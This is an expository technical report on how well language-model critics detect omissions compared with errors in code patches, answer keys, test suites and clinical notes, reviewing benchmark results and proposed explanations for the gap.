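# How well AI critics detect omissions, compared with errors, in code and specifications

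## What counts as an omission, and how a critic's recall is measured

An AI critic is a language model asked to find flaws in a piece of work, such as a patch to a program, a requirements document or a formal specification. Critics matter more as language models write more of that work. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which a coding agent returns a patch with a confident summary and the user has to decide whether the patch does the job. The patch's flaws can be errors, meaning content that is wrong, or omissions, meaning content that should be there but is missing. Measuring whether critics find omissions as often as errors requires definitions that work for programs, documents and specifications alike.

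A short Python function shows the difference. Its requirement is "Return the share of marks that are at or above the pass mark. For an empty list, return 0."

```python
def pass_rate(marks, pass_mark):
    passed = 0
    for mark in marks:
        if mark > pass_mark:
            passed += 1
    return passed / len(marks)
```

The comparison in the fourth line is wrong and should be `>=`. Under the requirement, a student who scores exactly the pass mark has passed, but the function counts that student as a failure. The function also has no branch for an empty list, so if a class has no marks, the last line divides by zero and the program stops with an exception instead of returning 0.

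The absent branch is an omission, meaning content that should be present but is not. This report compares omissions with errors, meaning content that is present but wrong, and uses "flaw" for both. The artifact is the thing under review. The reference is whatever shows what the artifact should contain, which here is the two-sentence requirement.

Other fields make the same distinction in different terms. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, calls a fabricated citation an error of commission and a controlling authority missing from the draft an error of omission. Engineers also create both kinds of fault when they deliberately inject faults into software. The tool in *ProFIPy* (2020) can create an omission by deleting a function call or a small IF block with its statements, and an error by passing a wrong parameter to a function.

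### Where the reference lies

An omission exists only relative to a reference, and critics differ in how much of the reference they have. In the example above, the reference is stated alongside the code, so the critic only needs to compare the code with the sentence about empty lists.

Without that sentence in the requirement, nothing mentions empty lists. But the last line of the function still divides by the length of a list, and an experienced programmer knows to guard such a division. A guard in a neighbouring function would be another clue. Here the reference is inferable from the artifact or from common practice.

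Finally, suppose the school records an absent student as −1 and its rules leave absent students out of the pass rate, but the function counts them as failures. If neither the requirement nor the code hints at this convention, the critic has no reference that would reveal the omission, and a critic that checks the code faithfully against the requirement will approve it.

This three-way classification is not standard, but it is used here to compare studies that put the reference in different places. Comparing a patch with a requirement on the same page is a different task from supplying a fact that no page contains, so recall on stated references is weak evidence about recall on absent ones. The reference's location depends on the critic's materials as well as on the flaw. For example, if the critic is given the school's rulebook, the −1 convention becomes a stated reference. The boundary between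 inferable and absent references is the less definite one, because it depends on what a given model has learned.

The nearest precedent comes from requirements engineering. *Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023) separates internal completeness, which concerns what a reader can deduce from the requirements alone, from external completeness, which concerns everything suggested by outside sources such as stakeholders, higher-level requirements and descriptions of existing systems. External completeness is always relative, because the sources may have gaps and there may be nobody who knows all of them. The classification used here splits external completeness in two, according to whether the critic has the source.

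The lack of a reference matters most for proposals to prove AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A valid proof can still mislead if the world model omits something that affects the outcome, and the reference for identifying that omission is the world itself.

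### Borderline cases and the labelling rule

Many flaws can be described as either an omission or an error. For example, if a function crashes on a null value, the flaw could be called a missing null check or incorrect handling of null. Existing classification schemes differ in how they classify such flaws.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, part of a widely used list of software and hardware weaknesses, uses "missing" for behaviour that the developer has not attempted, "incorrect" for behaviour that the developer attempted but got wrong, and "improper" for either. But a reviewer often has to guess what the developer attempted.

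In *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control*, Chillarege defines a defect as a necessary change and classifies it by what someone changes to fix it, which a reviewer can observe. IBM laboratories adopted his scheme. But its "checking" type covers both missing checks and incorrect ones, so counts of checking defects cannot separate omissions from errors. *On Defect Taxonomies*, a draft page from Freie Universität Berlin, suits this comparison better. It defines a defect as a deviation from the nearest correct document, and the aspects by which it says defects can differ include whether the most likely repair is an addition, deletion or modification.

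Building on those two ideas, the rest of this report labels each flaw by the smallest repair that makes the artifact correct. If the repair leaves the existing content in force and adds a unit to it (a statement, a branch, a check, a requirement, a constraint), the flaw is an omission. If the repair has to alter or remove existing content, the flaw is an error. A single character does not count as a unit, so a flaw repaired by changing `>` to `>=` is an error, because the repair alters an existing condition. By this rule, a missing null check is an omission and a null check on the wrong variable is an error, even though the user sees the same crash.

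Published counts use each study's own labels, which sometimes depart from the rule. For example, Guo and colleagues classify a patch to the Django web framework as an omission, although its guard is too permissive rather than missing.

The term "omission" is also ambiguous because a specification can be described by its text or by the set of things it accepts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the accepted set in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They call a candidate an over-inclusion if the model-written specification accepts it but a correct one does not, and an omission if a correct specification accepts it but the model-written one does not. For an answer key that lists every acceptable answer, the two views agree, because a line missing from the key is a member missing from the set. For a test suite or a formal specification, they give different labels, because leaving out a constraint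 makes the accepted set larger and inventing a requirement makes it smaller. Chen and colleagues found that model-written test suites rejected many correct programs because the models had invented requirements. The labelling rule goes by the text, so it counts an invented requirement as an error and a missing constraint as an omission.

### Recall and the rates that go with it

Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. Guo and colleagues call it catch and define it as the probability that the reviewer rejects a defective patch. The false alarm rate is the share of sound artifacts that the critic flags, which Guo and colleagues call over-rejection when the artifacts are patches. Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are right, and users who read those reports will notice it first.

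Suppose three critics each review the same 20 patches, of which 10 are flawed and 10 are sound.

| Critic | Flawed patches rejected | Sound patches rejected | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Suspicious | 9 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Selective | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

Ranking these critics by recall alone puts them in the wrong order, because the output of the critic with perfect recall gives the user no information and that of the suspicious critic gives very little.

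Real critics can have results like those in the suspicious row. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, an organised but unchecked summary of the evidence about each patch in a set of 32 Django tasks. It rejected 0.91 of the 11 defective patches and 0.86 of the 21 acceptable ones, which corresponds to 10 and 18 rejections. Of the 28 patches it rejected, 10 (36 percent) were defective, compared with 34 percent if it had rejected all 32 without reading them.

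One correction is to subtract the false alarm rate from recall. The difference, called Youden's J, is zero for a critic whose verdicts are unrelated to the flaws. Chen and colleagues planted flaws in answer keys, asked models to review the keys, and subtracted the false alarm rate on clean keys. The corrected detection rate was 0.30 for wrongly included items and 0.09 for missing ones. The interval for missing items runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the data do not rule out that the models had no ability to detect them.

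Precision needs more care, because it depends on how common flaws are. If b is the share of artifacts with a flaw, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

A critic's precision depends on how common flaws are. With a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, a critic has a precision of 0.80 when half the artifacts have a flaw, but 0.17 when one in twenty does. Many experiments use balanced sets, so their precision figures do not apply to a codebase in which most patches are sound.

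Some critics may also abstain. Guo and colleagues let the critic answer "uncertain" and keep those cases in the denominator, so that recall, the miss rate (defective patches that the critic accepts) and the abstention rate on defective patches add up to one. A critic that sees ten defective patches, rejects five, accepts one and abstains on four has a recall of 0.5, which would rise to 0.83 if the abstentions were excluded. They also report coverage, the share of cases that the critic decides, next to risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong, because a critic can lower its risk by abstaining on hard cases.

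Paired discrimination avoids having to choose a threshold for flagging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test models that check AI-written clinical notes against the consultation transcript. Each flawed note has a twin that is identical except for the flaw. The measure is the share of pairs in which the critic scores the flawed note below its twin, plus half the share that are ties. If the critic orders four of ten pairs correctly and one wrongly, and ties the other five, the result is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. Chance is 0.5, which is also the result for a critic that gives every note the same score.

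Fox and colleagues treat this number as a ceiling on capability, since nobody who deploys a critic has the sound twin to compare with. A critic that scored every flawed note a tenth of a point below its twin would reach a perfect 1.0, but if the scores of sound notes vary by two points, no single threshold can usefully separate flawed notes from sound ones. They therefore also measure detection on single notes, always next to the false alarm rate. Two of their critic designs, which gave yes-or-no verdicts on both faithfulness and completeness, flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32 percent of the clean notes.

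Studies also differ in what they count as a catch. If the critic only accepts or rejects the whole artifact, a rejection for a bad reason counts as much as one for a good reason. A critic that rejected `pass_rate` because of its variable names would score a catch. A stricter count gives credit only when the critic names the flaw. This matters particularly for omissions, because a vague remark that something may be missing is true of almost any document and doesn't tell the author what to add.

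Measuring recall also requires knowing how many real flaws there are. *From Process to Evidence* contrasts AI drafting with document review in litigation, where the set of documents is fixed and the share of relevant ones found has a clear meaning. A newly written document doesn't come with a count of its flaws. Omissions are especially hard to count because someone must first list what should be there. To get a count, researchers plant flaws themselves, run tests that the critic cannot see, or ask experts, and each method counts only the flaws it can reveal.

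Expert answer keys have omissions too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinical notes from two public collections, written by clinicians and commonly used as the standard for judging other notes. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript of its consultation, and in the larger collection 56 percent of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. If a critic correctly reported that a new note lacked one of those facts, scoring against such a key would count the report as a false alarm.

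## Why a missing item may be harder to find than a wrong one

A reviewer can check a wrong item that is on the page, but to notice a missing one, they have to know from some other source that it should be there. Three arguments build on this intuition. They attribute the difficulty to the logic of reviewing, the number of things that could be missing, and the architecture of language models. However, running a program can turn many of its omissions into visible errors.

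### The witness argument

Chen and colleagues describe the problem using sets. The candidate space V contains everything that could belong to an answer key or other specification. The acceptable set S⋆ contains the candidates that really belong, and the authored set Ŝ contains those that the author's version accepts. The over-inclusions are therefore Ŝ \ S⋆, and the omissions are S⋆ \ Ŝ.

Suppose an author is asked to list the prime numbers below 20 and writes 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17. The list wrongly includes 9 and omits 19. A reviewer who tests each of the eight entries will find the 9 but not the missing 19. To find the 19, the reviewer has to test numbers that are not on the list, which means repeating the author's work.

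In Observation 2, Chen and colleagues assume that the reviewer has a perfect membership test, which gives the right answer for any candidate the reviewer can name. They also assume that the reviewer can test fewer candidates than there are outside Ŝ and has no independent check on completeness, such as the size of S⋆. Testing every entry of Ŝ exposes every over-inclusion. But at least one candidate outside Ŝ remains untested, and two versions of S⋆ could differ only in that candidate. The reviewer would get the same answers under both, so it cannot certify that nothing is missing. To locate an omission, it needs a witness, in this case an acceptable item that the author left out, and producing one is itself authoring.

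A reviewer who only removes wrong entries can therefore raise the share of entries that belong, but not the share of S⋆ that the list covers. After enough rounds of such review, the only remaining flaws are omissions.

Observation 2 is a result about information, so it applies to people as much as to models. It means a reviewer can't certify that nothing is missing, though they may still happen to name a missing item. Partial knowledge also helps. For example, a reviewer who knows there are eight primes below 20 can strike out the 9, count seven remaining entries, and conclude that one is missing without knowing which.

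The witness argument works only when there are too many candidates outside Ŝ to test. The example has eleven, and a patient reviewer could test them all. Chen and colleagues found that a critic detected wrongly included items better than missing ones, but their critic had the full list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as whether a word contains a double letter. Checking all 15 words would have revealed every wrongly included or missing item, so the witness argument alone cannot explain that gap.

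The argument also assumes that the reviewer can go through the authored set entry by entry. That works for an answer key but not for a formal specification, which may accept infinitely many programs. The evidence of a missing constraint in a specification is a wrong program that it accepts. Nobody has written that program down, so the reviewer has to search for it, for example by making small changes to a correct program. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claim about detectability to word lists and do not extend it to test suites.

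### The search argument

Critics do suggest additions, but choosing the right ones is difficult because every artifact leaves out countless things and should leave out nearly all of them. The precision formula given earlier shows the effect on precision, with b now the share of the critic's candidate additions that are truly missing.

If a critic with a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 considers 200 possible additions, of which 4 are truly missing, it reports on average 3.2 of the missing items and 19.6 of the other 196. Its precision is 3.2 / 22.8, or about 0.14, so roughly six reports in seven are wrong. A critic with the same recall and false alarm rate that checks 40 items on the page, 4 of them wrong, makes on average 3.2 correct reports and 3.6 false ones, for a precision of 0.47. To match that precision on the additions, the critic would have to cut its false alarm rate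 to about 0.018.

Chen and colleagues use the same formula to help explain why models that judge candidates well on a balanced set write poor sets of their own when the choice is open-ended. The formula applies equally to a critic that proposes additions, because the critic chooses from the same open-ended space.

Errors can be rare too. If a critic checks every line of a 10,000-line program with one wrong line, b, the share of candidates that are real flaws, is 0.0001. Rarity makes omissions harder to find than errors only if the critic has to consider more candidates for each real omission than for each real error. That depends on the reference the critic checks against. A requirement with ten clauses gives the critic ten things to look for, whereas "anything a good engineer would have added" sets no obvious limit.

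Some experimental results fit the argument. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The models tended to score lower when fewer lines were missing, which is what a smaller b would produce. Fu and colleagues suggest instead that scattered gaps keep interrupting a model as it reproduces the text. Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes provides a clearer case. One of their critics listed about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them all. It flagged 98.7 percent of the sound notes, because a good note leaves out many of those facts.

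One remedy is to raise b by narrowing the candidates. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) does this for summaries of patient records. Its system learns from clinicians' past summaries which sentences of a record they tend to include, then reports only the high-ranking sentences that a new summary does not cover. This works because the record is available as a reference and the past summaries show what matters in it.

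### The attention hypothesis

Neither argument explains why models struggle with *AbsenceBench* at all. They are given both the original document and the edited version, and a simple program could find the missing lines by comparing the two. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the transformer, the architecture of the language models they tested. A transformer processes text using attention. At each position, it forms a query, compares the query with a key at each position available to it, and draws information mostly from the best matches. A missing line has no position in the text, so there is no key for a query to match.

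Fu and colleagues call this an "initial hypothesis". Their main evidence is that models did better when a placeholder marked each gap. But placeholders also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help a human proofreader too. A better control would put the same marker between every pair of lines, whether or not anything was missing there. That would give attention a position for each possible gap without revealing where something is missing. Fox and colleagues, who apply the hypothesis to critics of clinical notes, point out that nobody can insert placeholders in practice without already knowing what is missing.

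Attention appears able to represent some absences, contrary to a strong version of the hypothesis, which says it cannot represent any. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes internal features that respond to a token unless some other token is present. In one example, the word "twitter" suppresses a feature by drawing attention away from the token that activates it, so the feature's activity indicates that "twitter" is absent. This is still far from noticing that a program lacks an access check, because the feature depends on one particular word that training has made relevant.

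More direct evidence would come from comparing a model's attention when it finds an omission with its attention when it misses one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) applied this kind of test to a different failure, miscounting repeated words. One explanation was that attention collapses onto a few of the identical words. The study measured how widely attention spread over the list in five small open models and rejected that explanation, because the spread was nearly the same when the models failed as when they succeeded (an entropy of 2.17 against 2.13 in one model). The measure was averaged over all layers, which could hide a difference in a few of them, but even this test has not yet been done for omissions.

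Comparing models with people would also help separate these explanations, because the witness and search arguments apply to both, while the attention hypothesis applies only to transformers. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted errors. This suggests that models' greater difficulty with omissions has a cause specific to models, but the physicians had a different task and different texts, and Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as indicative only.

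### Turning omissions into errors by running the program

A critic who only reads the earlier `pass_rate` function has to notice that it lacks a branch for an empty list. Running `pass_rate([], 50)` shows the bug directly, because the call raises an exception instead of returning 0, and the error message gives a line number.

This conversion requires an artifact that runs, an input that reaches the gap, and some way to tell that the output is wrong, which software testers call an oracle. The oracle is another form of the reference. For the empty list, the requirement specifies the right output. Even without the requirement, the crash would suggest a flaw, since programs are rarely meant to crash.

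The conversion fails when there is no oracle. For example, the school records absent students as −1 and has an unstated rule for counting them. With marks of 60 and −1 and a pass mark of 50, the function returns 0.5, while the school's rule gives 1.0. Someone who has not seen the rule would have no reason to think 0.5 is wrong. In other cases, no input can expose the omission. If the school also disregards any exam interrupted by a fire alarm, no call to the function can reveal that the rule is missing, because the function has no parameter for interruptions. The conversion is also impossible for a requirements document, which cannot be run.

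When a program can be run, finding an input that exposes a bug may be easier than predicting the correct output. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, write test suites for 164 short Python problems. Only 21 percent of the suites accepted a solution known to be correct. The researchers then ran that solution on the model's inputs and replaced each wrong expected output with the one the solution returned. After this repair, 69 percent of the suites accepted the solution, and those suites still rejected about 95 percent of a separate set of wrong programs. So the model had mostly chosen good inputs but predicted their outputs badly. However, the repair needed a correct program, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining one may be the whole task.

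### What the arguments predict

If these accounts are right, a bigger model, more reasoning and a better prompt should each help under different conditions.

| Account | Larger models | Longer reasoning | Better prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Name more missing items, but cannot certify completeness in an open-ended space | Helps if the critic can work through the candidates or apply a rule | Help if they supply a list, a count or a source |
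| Search | Help only if false positives become rarer | Helps if it goes into checking candidates rather than proposing more | Asking for more omissions adds false alarms; narrowing the candidates raises precision |
| Attention | Help little without a change of architecture | Helps if the model writes out what should be there | Help if they add text that stands for the possible gap |
| Execution | Help to choose inputs and predict outputs | Helps to trace what the code does | Help if they ask for a failing input and the critic has an oracle |

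The evidence on model size fits the search argument. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter critic with a 72-billion-parameter one, the larger critic recovered more of the words missing from answer keys. But wrong additions to correct keys also rose, from about 1.2 to 5.5 per key.

Longer reasoning helps most when there is a rule to apply. With reasoning on, but not without it, GPT-5.1 listed the words that satisfied a stated rule almost as well as it judged them one at a time. In writing test suites, where the model has to work out the right behaviour from a description, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1. These tasks tested authoring, so the results apply to critics to the extent that finding an omission means repeating the author's work. In *AbsenceBench*, which tested models from early 2025 and before, reasoning improved scores by only 7.9 percent and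 used about 8,000 extra tokens, nearly three times the length of the average document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the original to find the gaps, which might be a way to work around having nothing to attend to where text is missing.

Chen and colleagues tried four prompts asking a model to list matching words. Its score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, compared with 0.76 when the same model judged the words one at a time. Fox and colleagues found that most changes of wording affected how readily a critic flagged notes but did not make it much better at telling flawed notes from sound ones. Having the critic list the facts and check each one restored some of its ability to detect flaws. That improvement is consistent with all three arguments, because a list of facts names the candidates, limits their number and gives the model text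 to attend to.

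## Experiments that plant both omissions and errors

Researchers who delete something from a sound document know what is missing, so they can count how often a critic finds the gap. If they also plant errors in the same kind of document, they can compare the critic's detection rates for omissions and errors. Fu and colleagues did this in *AbsenceBench*, where they gave the critic the complete original to compare against. Chen and colleagues did it with answer keys, and in their main experiment the critic had to rely on its own knowledge of English.

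### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* has 4,302 tasks built from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and its diff lists the lines added and removed. Fu and colleagues deleted about 10 percent of the lines in each document. In pull requests, they deleted only lines that the diff marked as added or removed and that occurred once in it. They then gave the model the original and the shortened version, which together averaged about 5,000 tokens, and asked it to list exactly the missing lines.

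The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, shown here out of 100. Recall alone would reward a model for copying out the whole original. A model that listed every line eligible for deletion would have perfect recall but a precision of about 0.1, so its F1 would be about 18.

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, all of them now old. These are some of the results:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
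|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

No model scored above 40.0 on pull requests, and the weakest did no better than it would have by listing every line. Success in the other domains did not carry over to code. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2, and beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on poems and numbers, but it scored lower than GPT-4o on pull requests.

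The small average gain from reasoning was uneven. Claude's score on pull requests rose by about four points, while its score on poems fell slightly. Gemini's reasoning averaged 5.7 times the length of the document.

Fu and colleagues also ran three of the models on a version of the task with inserted lines instead of deleted ones. An inserted line counts as an error under the labelling rule, because the repair removes it. In a separate test, they marked each gap with a placeholder that read "missing line". The scores on pull requests were:

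| Model | Inserted lines | Deleted lines | Deleted lines, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.1 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

On poems, all three models scored about 99.5 on insertions. Across poems and pull requests, they scored an average of 56.9 points lower on deletions than on insertions.

However, the planted errors were unusually easy to spot. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt described them as lines about Harry Potter characters. A model can pick such a line out of a code diff without looking at the original, but it has to compare the two versions to find a deleted line. Some of the 56.9 points therefore reflect the choice of insertions.

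Marking the gaps with a "missing line" placeholder raised the three models' average score across all three domains from 47.5 to 65.8. Fu and colleagues report the gain as 41.9 percent, or 35.7 percent when they include a less effective marker made of underscores, but these are relative gains and can't be compared with the 56.9-point drop. On pull requests, the marker closed between a quarter and a half of the distance to the insertion score. With the gaps marked, the model only has to find the same place in the original and copy the line. The best model still scored only 64.9, so some of the difficulty must lie in matching and copying code rather than in noticing that a line is missing.

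### Newer models on the same task

Later tests suggest that omissions have become easy to detect in poems and number sequences but remain hard to detect in pull requests. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a file format for describing benchmarks, had a coding agent rebuild *AbsenceBench* and run it on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The model scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On pull requests, it scored 23.4 with one version of the agent's code and 44.7 with another. Since the score can nearly double depending on the implementation, differences of a few points between models on pull requests mean little. Fu and colleagues did not compute error bars because repeated runs were too expensive.

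*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer insertion control. Its insertions suit each domain, such as synthetic code changes for pull requests and synthetic clauses for legal contracts, and match the real lines in length. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored near the maximum on insertions in pull requests. The paper describes the same models' scores on the deletion task as far from that maximum. So the asymmetry remains without the Harry Potter lines, although a model might still recognise some synthetic insertions by their style.

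Tong and colleagues mainly studied the effect of stray spaces that break up words, as often happens in scanned documents. When they inserted a space after the first character of more of the strings in a pull request, all three models became better at finding the deleted lines. The lines were still missing, so absence alone cannot explain the low scores on code. Tong and colleagues suggest that the spaces split long identifiers into pieces that the models can process more easily.

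On legal contracts, reasoning consistently improved GPT-5.2's scores but did not help Gemini 3 Flash in most conditions.

There appear to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026, so the task may be closer to solved than these results suggest. The benchmark measures whether a model can find omissions by reading, which matters less for a critic that can run programs, because an ordinary file comparison finds every deleted line.

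### Repairing an answer key

Chen and colleagues took 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each set was the answer key to a question asking for every word with a given meaning. For example, the key for "a motor vehicle with four wheels" might contain "car", "auto", "automobile" and "motorcar".

The researchers made three versions of each key. One was unchanged, one had two extra words that were related but wrong, and one lacked two of its correct words. They asked models to repair the key by naming words to remove and words to add. A planted error counted as found only if the model said to remove it, and an omission only if the model said to add the deleted word.

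| Model | Extra words found | Missing words found | Removals per unchanged key | Additions per unchanged key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.706 | 0.100 | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.860 | 0.148 | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.860 | 0.375 | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models found extra words about six to seven times as often as missing ones, and the largest about 2.3 times as often. But the columns for unchanged keys show that all three models edited freely. The keys had between three and eight words, so the smallest model removed roughly a quarter to two-thirds of a correct key. Some of its success with planted errors must have come from removing so much. The largest model removed less and still found as many errors, so it was better at handling them. It also found more omissions, but it made many more additions to unchanged keys.

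Some of those additions may have been correct, because WordNet is incomplete. If a model suggests a synonym that WordNet lacks, the scoring counts it as a false addition. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat measured precision as a lower bound when models write answer keys from scratch. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer's additions, so 5.46 is an upper limit on the number of wrong words that the largest model added per key. Recall on the planted omissions is more reliable, because the deleted words did belong to the key.

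To remove this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 15-word lists and simple rules described earlier, where a program can check every answer. They used GPT-5.1 on both kinds of key for this comparison. In the table, "clean-key edits" is the share of unchanged keys on which the reviewer made an edit of the same type.

| Key | Planted flaw | Found | Clean-key edits | Difference |
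|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Extra words | 0.943 | 0.640 | +0.303 |
| Word list | Missing words | 0.636 | 0.544 | +0.092 |
| WordNet | Extra words | 0.858 | 0.654 | +0.204 |
| WordNet | Missing words | 0.569 | 0.842 | −0.273 |

GPT-5.1 added words to more than half of the word lists that were already complete, where any addition was certainly wrong. This confirms that over-adding is a real fault and not just a result of gaps in WordNet. An earlier run of the same test gave differences of 0.28 for extra words and 0.04 for missing ones, which are in the same order as the later results but differ in size.

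The negative figure for WordNet does not mean that the reviewer did worse than guessing. To find an omission, the reviewer had to name the deleted word, but any addition to an unchanged key counted against it. Youden's J would compare the same event on changed and unchanged keys. The mismatch affects errors less, because a key contains only a few words and a careless removal has a fair chance of hitting a planted one, whereas a careless addition can be almost any word in English. The subtraction therefore exaggerates the difficulty of omissions, especially on WordNet. A better reading is that GPT-5.1 could often name the missing words, but its additions were a poor sign that anything was missing.

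Chen and colleagues also report on a school-assessment system they operated, in which models wrote the answer keys. The flaws diagnosed in those keys included 316 omissions and 33 wrongly included answers. Repeated review reduced the wrong inclusions while omissions rose, as expected from the witness argument. This is weak evidence because the evaluator that diagnosed the flaws confirmed only 25 percent of its own failing verdicts on such questions when it rechecked them.

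### When models write the tests

A test suite also decides what counts as correct, but the suites in Chen and colleagues' study had a different main flaw, which was that they rejected most correct solutions. The study used 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions to the 164 Python problems described earlier. Qwen2.5 models of four sizes judged individual solutions fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 (out of 1), yet the test suites they wrote accepted only 19 to 42 percent of the correct solutions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 did little better, at 36 and 44 percent.

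The Qwen suites rejected 94 to 98 percent of the wrong solutions, but that alone does not show that they covered the requirements, because a suite that rejects almost all solutions will also reject most wrong ones. The usual problem with the suites was a wrong expected output. The 14-billion-parameter model's suites that still failed after the repair described earlier all contained an invented requirement, an exception for some input that the problem description did not mention.

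Chen and colleagues reduced false rejections by discarding every suite that rejected one known-correct solution. Before this filter, the Qwen suites rejected between 58 and 81 percent of other correct solutions; afterward, they rejected about 5 percent or less. Only 20 to 39 percent of the suites passed. The filter worked less well on solutions written by other families of models, for which the false rejection rate of one set of filtered suites rose from 1.0 to 6.4 percent.

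These results limit how far the answer-key findings generalise. A critic that relies on model-written tests may reject a correct patch because the tests contain errors, even if the tests omit very little.

### What changes with reasoning

Most of Chen and colleagues' results come from models that answered without reasoning first. Of their findings, the gap between listing the words that satisfy a rule and judging words one by one changed most when models could reason first. GPT-5.1's F1 score for listing rose from 0.673 to 0.976, compared with 0.984 for judging. Claude Opus 4.8's listing score rose from 0.881 to 0.964, leaving a small gap.

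Reasoning helped less consistently with test suites. On 80 problems, it raised the F1 score of Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 0.650 to 0.864, still below the model's score for judging solutions. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.558 to 0.477, but a drop that small could be noise. Chen and colleagues did not test reasoning on WordNet, where there is no rule to apply.

These tests concern authoring rather than review. Of the review results, the word-list result is the most likely to change with reasoning, because checking 15 words against a rule closely resembles the task that reasoning nearly solved.

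### From deleted lines to missing requirements

*AbsenceBench* and the word lists give the critic a stated reference, while the WordNet keys require it to rely on its own knowledge. GPT-5.1's gap in raw recall between errors and omissions was no wider without a stated reference. Its recall was 0.31 higher for extra words than for missing ones on the word lists, and 0.29 higher on WordNet. The share of complete keys to which it added words rose from 0.54 on the word lists to 0.84 on WordNet, though some of those additions may have been genuine synonyms.

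So critics can miss omissions even when they have the reference. *One note in three* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical notes, which are more realistic documents. Critics given the consultation transcript had paired discrimination scores of 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content.

Neither line deletion nor word lists closely resemble a missing requirement. Deleting a line from finished code often leaves a trace. Without `passed = 0`, the earlier `pass_rate` function still adds 1 to `passed`, and a programmer can see that the variable has no starting value. By contrast, the branch for empty lists was never there, and no other line depends on it. Random deletion also treats a closing bracket and a security check alike, although a reviewer would care far more about the security check. In a word list, each word belongs or doesn't belong regardless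 of the others, whereas one requirement can make another necessary or redundant.

These differences mean that a low score on *AbsenceBench* does not show that a model would overlook a missing security check. The model may know from many other programs that such a check belongs there, and it can notice the absence without comparing two long texts line by line. Fu and colleagues warn that even solving the benchmark would not prove that a model can handle omissions in general, because the benchmark tests only deleted text and supplies the original.

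A more closely matched experiment would take a complete requirements document and make two flawed copies, one with a requirement deleted and one with the same requirement altered. The critic would review the original and each copy separately, without seeing the others. The omission and the error would then be matched in importance, and the review of the original would measure false alarms on the same text. But this design could only test omissions of requirements that someone had already thought to write down.

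## Missing behaviour in patches written by coding agents

Coding agents leave out behaviour that no experimenter chose in advance, and a project's own tests can reveal some of these omissions. Guo and colleagues used such tests to label 411 traces. Each trace records an agent's attempt at a programming task, including its steps, patch and final summary. They then asked weaker models to judge the patches and varied what these critics saw.

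### Labelling patches by running tests

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from issues that users reported to open-source projects. Each task has two groups of official tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and should keep passing. Guo and colleagues removed any tests the agent had added, ran both groups, and sorted the failures into omissions, regressions (patches that break existing behaviour) and submissions with no code change.

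| Agent and language | Acceptable | Omissions | Regressions | No code change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Python | 53 | 76 | 9 | 16 | 154 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 15 | 33 | 1 | 10 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4, nine other languages | 38 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Python | 23 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 120 |

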